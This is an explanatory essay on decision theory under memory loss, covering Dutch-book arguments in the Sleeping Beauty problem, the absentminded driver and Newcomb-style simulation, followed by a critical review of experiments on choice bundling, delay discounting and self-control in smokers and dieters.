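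One way to test these answers is to look for a set of bets that Beauty would accept one by one but that must lose money overall. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) sets out an example by Christopher Hitchcock.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Bet at each waking | +10 | −10 |
| Total if she takes every bet | −5 | −5 |

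A halfer who follows causal decision theory finds every bet fair and would take them all on slightly better terms. A halfer who follows evidential decision theory refuses the waking bet. If she accepts it now, she infers that she also accepts it on any other waking, so tails would cost her 20. The bet is then worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5.

Thirders refuse it too, but a bookie can guarantee that evidential thirders lose by offering bets in the other direction. In an invented example, each waking bet loses 15 on heads and wins 5 on tails, and the Sunday bet wins 13 on heads and loses 12 on tails. The Sunday bet gains 0.50 on average, so anyone would take it. A person who takes every bet loses 2 whichever way the coin lands. The next table gives the value of each waking bet to Beauty when she wakes.

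| Beauty's beliefs and rule | Hitchcock's waking bet | Reversed waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer, causal | 0 | −5 |
| Halfer, evidential | −5 | −2.50 |
| Thirder, causal | −3.33 | −1.67 |
| Thirder, evidential | −10 | +1.67 |

Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that two of these pairings, evidential halfers and causal thirders, are safe from all such bets, provided Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer explains why. Let P be the probability of a course of events before the experiment, N the number of times Beauty wakes in it, and X what one bet pays in it. Because she makes the bet N times, it is good on average if P × N × X, summed over all courses of events, is positive. An evidential halfer includes N by assuming that she bets the same way at every waking, and a causal thirder includes it in her probabilities. A causal halfer leaves N out, and an evidential thirder includes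 it twice, like the driver who updates and then fixes both exits.

The driver's puzzle therefore depends partly on how he updates, as Schwarz (2008) argues in *The Absentminded Driver*. A halfer at an exit keeps the probabilities he had in the bar for the three destinations. The plan is still worth 4p − 3p² to him, so if he also chooses one p for both exits together, he still chooses p = 2/3. A timeless chooser could avoid the double count in this way.

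Losing money on such bets counts against Beauty's reasoning only if the bookie knows no more than she does. Hitchcock also described a pair of bets that seems to guarantee thirders a loss, but it works only if the bookie offers the second bet only on Monday. If Beauty knew this, she would realise from the offer that it was Monday, return to a probability of 1/2 for heads, and refuse. In Hitchcock's case against halfers, the bookie could sleep and forget just as Beauty does and still make a profit.

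Conitzer mentions another set of bets, due to Kai Draper and Joel Pust, in which Beauty is first told that it is Monday. Whichever decision rule they follow, halfers are guaranteed to lose money on these bets unless they are "double halfers", who keep the probability of heads at 1/2 after hearing the day. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues accordingly pair evidential theory with a generalised form of double halving, and causal theory with generalised thirding. They treat these pairings as the two natural alternatives to choosing the best plan in advance.

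Both safe pairings of probabilities with a decision theory value the bets alike, so the bets can't show which pairing is correct. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers by arguing that causal decision theory doesn't suit the problem, since a Beauty who follows it believes her other self might do anything. A thirder could equally keep causal decision theory and blame the halfer's probabilities.

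### White rooms and black rooms

Conitzer's own bets guarantee a loss for evidential decision theorists, whatever their answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes on both days and, as before, has no memory of Monday when she wakes on Tuesday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

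On Sunday a bookie offers Beauty a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour. If Tuesday's room is grey, he offers the waking bet once, and she gains 22 on the Sunday bet and loses 24 on the waking bet. If it is the opposite colour, he offers the waking bet twice, and she loses 20 on the Sunday bet and gains 18 on the two waking bets. If she takes every bet, she therefore loses 2 either way.

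Suppose she wakes in a white room. Halfers and thirders agree that three equally likely cases remain: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. In two of the cases she also wakes in a black room, so a causal chooser values the bet at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2 and refuses. An evidential chooser reasons that if she accepts in white, she also accepts in black, since nothing about the bet depends on the colour. She values the bet at ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = +4 and accepts.

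Conitzer traces the error to a biased selection of cases. She could wake in a black room in three cases, and accepting there loses money only if the rooms are black and then grey. Seeing white walls rules out that case, so she counts the gains from accepting in a black room but not the loss. In ordinary Sleeping Beauty, the halfer's probabilities cancel the evidential chooser's extra counting. That works only when every similar occasion is also indistinguishable from the present one, and it fails here because white and black rooms are similar but easy to tell apart.

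An evidential Beauty could avoid the bet by denying that her choice in the white room is evidence about her choice in the black room. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. Even if Beauty is only 99 percent sure that she would make the same choice in both rooms, she still takes the bet.

A timeless chooser also values the bet at +4 if she updates on the white walls and treats one computation as settling both colours. She avoids this problem if each colour has its own computation, but that makes it harder to link two days that a person can tell apart. An updateless chooser compares policies using the odds from before the experiment. Accepting in both rooms is worth −3, accepting only in white is worth −1.50 and refusing is worth 0, so she refuses.

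Conitzer also constructs a version without memory loss. Two Beauties who reason alike share an account, and each wakes in only one colour of room. If both follow evidential theory and can't communicate, they lose 2 in every case. He concludes that the bets count seriously against evidential theory, but only in cases where a choice is evidence about other, similar choices. The bets don't seem to apply when a choice is evidence about something else, such as the contents of a predictor's box.

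### Choosers who are only partly alike

Causal thirders do well in these stories. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far this success extends. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might work by simulating the chooser. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person has a causal reason to take one box. If they are the simulation, taking one box gains $1,000,000 by making the predictor fill the box. If they are real, it costs $1,000, so on average it is better by $499,500.

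Cooper and colleagues extend this to other choosers who resemble a person without being exact copies. They use a function F, where F(p) is the probability that the other chooser cooperates if the first cooperates with probability p. In one example, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who wakes twice and must decide each time without remembering the other waking. Dorothea can treat Theodora as someone who runs three simulations of Dorothea at each waking. With probability 5/6, Theodora then does what most of the simulations did, and otherwise she does the opposite. If Dorothea has thirder beliefs, she should assign probability 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

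Cooper and colleagues prove that if F is smooth enough, some set of beliefs like this makes the best advance policy acceptable to a causal chooser. If F jumps, in some cases no reasonable beliefs will do this. Even when the best policy is acceptable, a worse one may be too, as with the two buttons. A person who had to believe they were probably a simulation before refusing a treat might find it easier to accept timeless theory. Cooper and colleagues also note that in their approach a person at any moment controls either their own act or the prediction, while in Yudkowsky and Soares's theory the person in effect controls both.

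When several people with poor memories play against each other, choosing only the present act has the advantage of guaranteeing a stable set of plans. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) shows that such games may have no stable set if each player compares whole plans and randomises afresh at each decision. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove that one always exists if players take their own other choices as given, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) likewise finds that every such game has a causal equilibrium. A stable set of plans is not necessarily a good one, as the example of pressing B on both days shows.

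### Putting the dates back

Updateless theory succeeds most clearly in these stories. Its followers earn 4/3 on the highway and 10 from the buttons, and they never accept bets that are sure to lose money overall. Followers of timeless theory also earn 10 from the buttons, but they need the right account of updating to match the other two results. Causal thirders also avoid sure losses in ordinary Sleeping Beauty and can keep to the driver's best plan, so only the button story gives a clear reason to treat two occasions as one choice.

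That reason depends on the missing memory. If the person remembers on Tuesday what they pressed on Monday, they will match it. Someone who foresees this presses A on Monday and gets 10, even if they decide each day separately. Piccione and Rubinstein cite a general result that people who remember everything they have seen and done never want to depart from the best plan they could make in advance. This assumes that their preferences stay the same and that nobody is predicting their choices.

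Being able to tell the occasions apart also adds options. A driver who could read the exit numbers would pass the first exit, leave at the second and get 4, which is the right choice under every theory. The two exits were a single choice only because he couldn't tell which was which, not because his reasoning at each was similar.

In the example of the 30 treats, suppose the person forgets each day overnight and wakes with no idea of the date. They can no longer follow the policy "eat today and never again." On average 14.5 days remain, so someone who treats all the days as one choice values eating at 1 − 2 × 14.5 = −28, even before counting the harm from treats already eaten. They therefore abstain, while a causal chooser still gains 1 by eating and eats every day.

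If the chooser can't tell the days apart, it also doesn't matter which day's preferences count. The only policies left are eating every day, never eating, and eating with some fixed probability each day, and the chooser prefers never eating both on the evening before and on every day of the month. With a calendar, the chooser can again make an exception for a single day, so the preferences on day 1 conflict with those on the evening before.

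Some real cases fall in between. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver may remember every intersection perfectly and still be unable to work out that this one is the seventeenth. Someone who snacks at a desk all day may similarly know the date but not whether this is their third biscuit or their sixth. Unless they start keeping count, they can't reliably follow a rule such as "stop after three" and have to choose between rules that treat every biscuit alike.

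## Do people who bundle their choices act differently?

People who know the date can always make an exception for today. Ainslie predicts that they will do so less often when they see today's choice as one of a series. Psychologists and economists have tested this by having people and animals choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, sometimes as a single choice and sometimes in a series.

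In some of these experiments, people make one decision for the whole series, so they can't take the smaller reward today and the larger ones afterwards. In others, they can choose differently each time, and the choices are linked only if people think of them that way. Only this second kind of experiment resembles deciding today as though for every day.

### When one decision settles the series

In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) gave rats two levers, one that delivered sugar water at once and one that delivered it after three seconds. In one condition each press brought a single reward, and in the other it brought the same reward three times in a row. When the two options were nearly balanced, the rats chose the delayed reward more often if each press brought three. Delayed rewards can therefore add up even for an animal that presumably makes no resolutions.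 But the delay was only three seconds, and because one press determined all three rewards, the rats had no chance to make an exception.

Kirby and Guastello (2001) found a similar effect in undergraduates, in an experiment that Ainslie describes. They used an auction to find the smallest early payment that each student preferred to a larger, later one. They then offered five such choices, several days apart. Students who had to take either all five early payments or all five later ones were much more likely to wait than students who expected to make five separate choices. They found the same pattern when the rewards were slices of pizza instead of money.

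Five payments are worth more than one, though, and people usually seem more patient when more money is at stake. In *Choice bundling, unpacked*, Stein and Madden (2021) therefore kept the totals constant. They asked 252 American adults online to imagine choosing between $500 now and $1,000 after a delay, and adjusted the delay until each person found the two about equally good. They then split the same sums into three or nine instalments. With three, the choice was between payments of about $167 starting now and payments of about $333 starting after the delay, with the same delay between instalments.

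Ainslie's discount curve predicts how much longer people should be willing to wait. Let D be the delay and x = k × D, where k measures impatience. A single $500 now and $1,000 later are equally good when x = 1. With three instalments, the options are equally good when

1 = 1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 + 2x) + 2/(1 + 3x)

which gives x ≈ 1.53, so the delay should be about half as long again. Someone who discounts at a constant rate should accept the same delay however many instalments there are.

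| Instalments | Typical delay people accepted | Predicted by Ainslie's curve | Predicted by a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days | (starting point) | (starting point) |
| 3 | 443 days | 407 days | 266 days |
| 9 | 715 days | 653 days | 266 days |

Ainslie's curve predicts choices here well on average but poorly for individuals. Stein and Madden made a separate prediction for each person, and the standard deviation of the errors corresponds to a factor of about seven. The money was imaginary, and some of the instalments could have been due more than a century later.

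The treat-eater's problem involves a later harm as well as a present pleasure, so it matters whether losses add up the way gains do. In *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022) asked 302 people who smoked at least 10 cigarettes a day about imaginary gains or losses of $900. They set each smoker's delay at the point where $900 had seemed worth half as much, then found the immediate sum that the smoker considered equivalent. Splitting the sums into three or nine parts made delayed amounts count for more, and the increase was larger for losses than for gains. The effects were small, and nine parts had no more effect than three. Almost a fifth of the smokers faced at least one delay longer than they could expect to live, but the effect remained when Stein and colleagues excluded them.

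These experiments support Ainslie's claim that the values of separate rewards roughly add up, but they don't favor one decision theory over another. If one press brings three rewards, all three are effects of the press, so causal, evidential and timeless decision theorists all count them the same way.

### When the experimenter only suggests a link

Kirby and Guastello also let students choose freely but told them that their present choice was the best guide to how they would choose every time. According to Stein and Madden, this made students significantly more likely to wait for food, but the effect for money was not significant.

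Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, compared a suggestion of this kind with a forced link. They recruited 30 regular smokers and 30 non-smokers, who made four decisions, two weeks apart, between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later. The researchers expected the suggestion to help smokers more because they thought non-smokers already tend to see such decisions as a series. Stein and Madden report that the suggestion alone significantly increased smokers' preference for the later money.

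A timeless decision theorist might give the smokers much the same advice. But smokers didn't have to accept the theory to respond to the suggestion, since evidential and causal decision theorists can also have reasons to hold out for the sake of later choices. Some may have done what they thought the experimenter wanted. Such a result can show that the suggestion changes what people choose, but not that they have a good reason to change.

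*Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) questions whether either experiment had shown even the change. This was partly self-criticism, because Ainslie and Don Ross had worked on both the paper and the experiment with smokers. Kirby and Guastello had said they would contact students again for their later choices, but never did. They hadn't controlled for the size of the rewards, and people often misunderstand the kind of auction they used. They had also told students as a fact that one choice predicts the rest, which was the hypothesis under test.

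Hofmeyr and colleagues had based each offer partly on the person's earlier answers, so someone who noticed this could pretend to be impatient to get better offers. Neither experiment had allowed for how an extra dollar is usually worth less to people who already have more. Ignoring this makes people look more impatient than they are, because part of what they demand for waiting makes up for the lower value of the extra dollars.

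### Free choices for real money

Ainslie and colleagues designed their own experiment to avoid these faults. They showed 230 students at Georgia State University ten screens, each with seven rows. A typical row offered a choice between $100 today and $109.59 in 28 days. The sooner amount was $10, $30, $60, $100 or $300, and the later amount added interest at annual rates from 5 to 500 percent. Different students faced different versions of the task.

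| Choices in each row | Students |
|---|---|
| Today or in 28 days | 35 |
| Tomorrow or in 29 days | 29 |
| In 35 days or in 63 days | 35 |
| Two pairs, free to differ | 37 |
| Two pairs, forced to match | 33 |
| Three pairs, free to differ | 31 |
| Three pairs, forced to match | 30 |

With two pairs, a student chose between today and 28 days, and then between 35 and 63 days for the same amounts. The third pair was 70 or 98 days. Choosing well in advance can by itself make people more patient, and the single-choice versions separate that effect from the effect of seeing a series. The experimenters used five amounts to measure how the size of the reward affected choices. The forced versions linked the choices as Kirby and Guastello had, and Ainslie and colleagues did not count an effect there as true bundling.

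A dice roll determined which row was paid, so every answer could matter. If the chosen amount was $100 or more, the student had only a one-in-ten chance of receiving it, decided by another roll. All these payments came through PayPal, even those due the same day, so that taking the money early was no more convenient than waiting.

To analyse the answers, Ainslie and colleagues assumed that some choices follow a constant discount rate and others follow a curve like Ainslie's. In their model

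P(choice) = π × P(choice under a constant rate) + (1 − π) × P(choice under the curve)

where π is the share of choices that the constant rate describes better. In the single-choice versions π was 29.5 percent. In the series versions it was 73.7 percent, an increase of about 44 percentage points. It was about 24 points lower with two pairs than with three. When they replaced Ainslie's curve with the β and δ rule that O'Donoghue and Rabin use, the increase was about 43 points.

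A higher π means people are more willing to wait as well as more consistent. Based on the estimates for single choices, and taking money at face value, someone who discounts at the constant rate would give up $100 today for about $100.65 in 28 days, while someone whose discounting follows the curve would want about $106.20. Estimated impatience within each group did not change significantly, so the effect came from more choices fitting the patient pattern.

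Ainslie and colleagues present this as the first properly controlled observation of bundling in people, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 44-point increase runs from about 7 points to 82. Each version had only one laboratory session, with about 30 students, so anything peculiar to that session could look like an effect of the version. The correction for the value of extra dollars used data from 171 other students. Because nobody took both a single-choice and a series version, the results can't show that the students who bundled were the ones who would otherwise have discounted along a curve.

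Ainslie and colleagues also report that students with two pairs in a row answered both almost identically. They call this consistent with a tendency towards constant discounting, but students who discounted along the curve would have answered nearly the same way. On the estimate above, such a student would want about $106.20 in 28 days instead of $100 today, and about $105.70 in 63 days instead of $100 in 35 days. The two answers would differ only if an offer fell within that gap of about 50 cents, and the seven offers on a $100 screen ran from about $100 to $138. The correction for extra dollars would widen the gap, but probably not by much.

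The free versions also differ from a diet because a student could take the smaller amount today and, on the same screen, lock in the larger amount for next month. This is like deciding to "eat today and never again", except that no later self could change the second answer. The students therefore had no reason to fear further lapses, which is the fear that Ainslie thinks keeps people from giving in. If they treated the pairs alike, they may have been following a general rule about waiting, or they may have found it natural to give matching answers to matching questions.

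Some consumer researchers have proposed that people instead show *less* self-control when they see a choice as the first of several. Someone might, for example, take the tastier, less healthy breakfast today because they expect to choose better on other days. Kirby and Guastello countered that expectation by telling students that their later choices would probably match the first. So a reminder that tomorrow will bring the same choice may help only people who expect to choose the same way tomorrow.

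Even if people reliably waited more often for money, that would not settle how they deal with temptation. In *Impulsivity and self-control as timeless concepts*, van Baal, Walasek and colleagues argue that choices between sooner and later rewards can't measure self-control, because self-control involves an inner conflict. Someone can calmly take $100 today, or choose the larger sum without thinking, so the answers alone don't show whether a student felt tempted.

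The obvious next step would be to teach smokers to see each cigarette as one of a series, then count how many quit. In 2022, Stein and colleagues knew of no clinical test of this approach.

### Lapses and rigid rules

The evidence on lapses comes mostly from addiction and dieting. Ainslie cites figures suggesting that most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, but only about 5 percent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. He attributes the difference to how clear the rule is. A smoker can draw a line between some cigarettes and none, but a dieter has to eat something and can always find another reasonable place to draw the line.

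The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, because they come from separate studies of different groups, and hunger differs from a craving for nicotine in many other ways. People may also quit smoking because of its price, their health or their families. A better test would randomly assign similar dieters to a strict or a flexible rule and record what each did after a first lapse.

Loopholes are another weakness of unclear rules. Ainslie and colleagues retell an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a smoker promises to pay a fine whenever friends or family catch her smoking, then arranges trips out of town to smoke unseen. Schelling thought such tricks explain why most addicts succeed only after several failed attempts, since they have to learn which rules have no loopholes. On this view, an early lapse can be useful if the person improves the rule instead of dropping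 it.

Ainslie and colleagues describe a worse outcome, in which someone who has failed badly stops applying willpower to one part of life. The person may come to believe "I have to smoke after a meal" and no longer see those cigarettes as a choice. This limits the damage to the rest of the rule, because smoking after dinner no longer counts as evidence about whether they will smoke at work. But the person has also given up hope of not smoking after meals.

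The opposite danger is excessive caution. People can't be sure how they will later interpret what they do today. Someone afraid of relapsing may therefore avoid harmless things that might look like a lapse, and then come to see doing them as a lapse too. Ainslie and colleagues suggest this can push people towards either rigid self-control or giving up. They say Monterosso and others (2002) observed a similar process in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but that experiment involved two people rather than one person on different days. They offer these patterns in individuals as reasons to study bundling, not as results of their own experiment.

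How much someone loses by following a rigid rule depends on how many more exceptions one exception would lead to. Suppose the treat-eater, judging from the long-run view that weights all days equally, has abstained for 11 days and goes to a wedding on day 12. The cake there would give 15 units of pleasure instead of the usual 6, and the usual 10 units of harm, so by itself it is worth +5, while an ordinary treat is worth −4. With 18 days left, the cake is worth eating if it leads to fewer than 1.25 extra treats, so it must raise the chance of eating on each later day by less than about 7 percentage points. Someone who believes that one exception would end the effort expects 18 extra treats and values the cake at 5 − 72 = −67. If the true increase is only 2 percentage points on each later day, they lose about 3.6 units by refusing the cake.

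The bundling experiments can't be used to estimate that increase. Kirby and Guastello never collected the later choices, and the students in the 2018 experiment and the people online gave all their answers in one session. To learn how much one exception matters, a dieter would have to watch what they do in the days after it.
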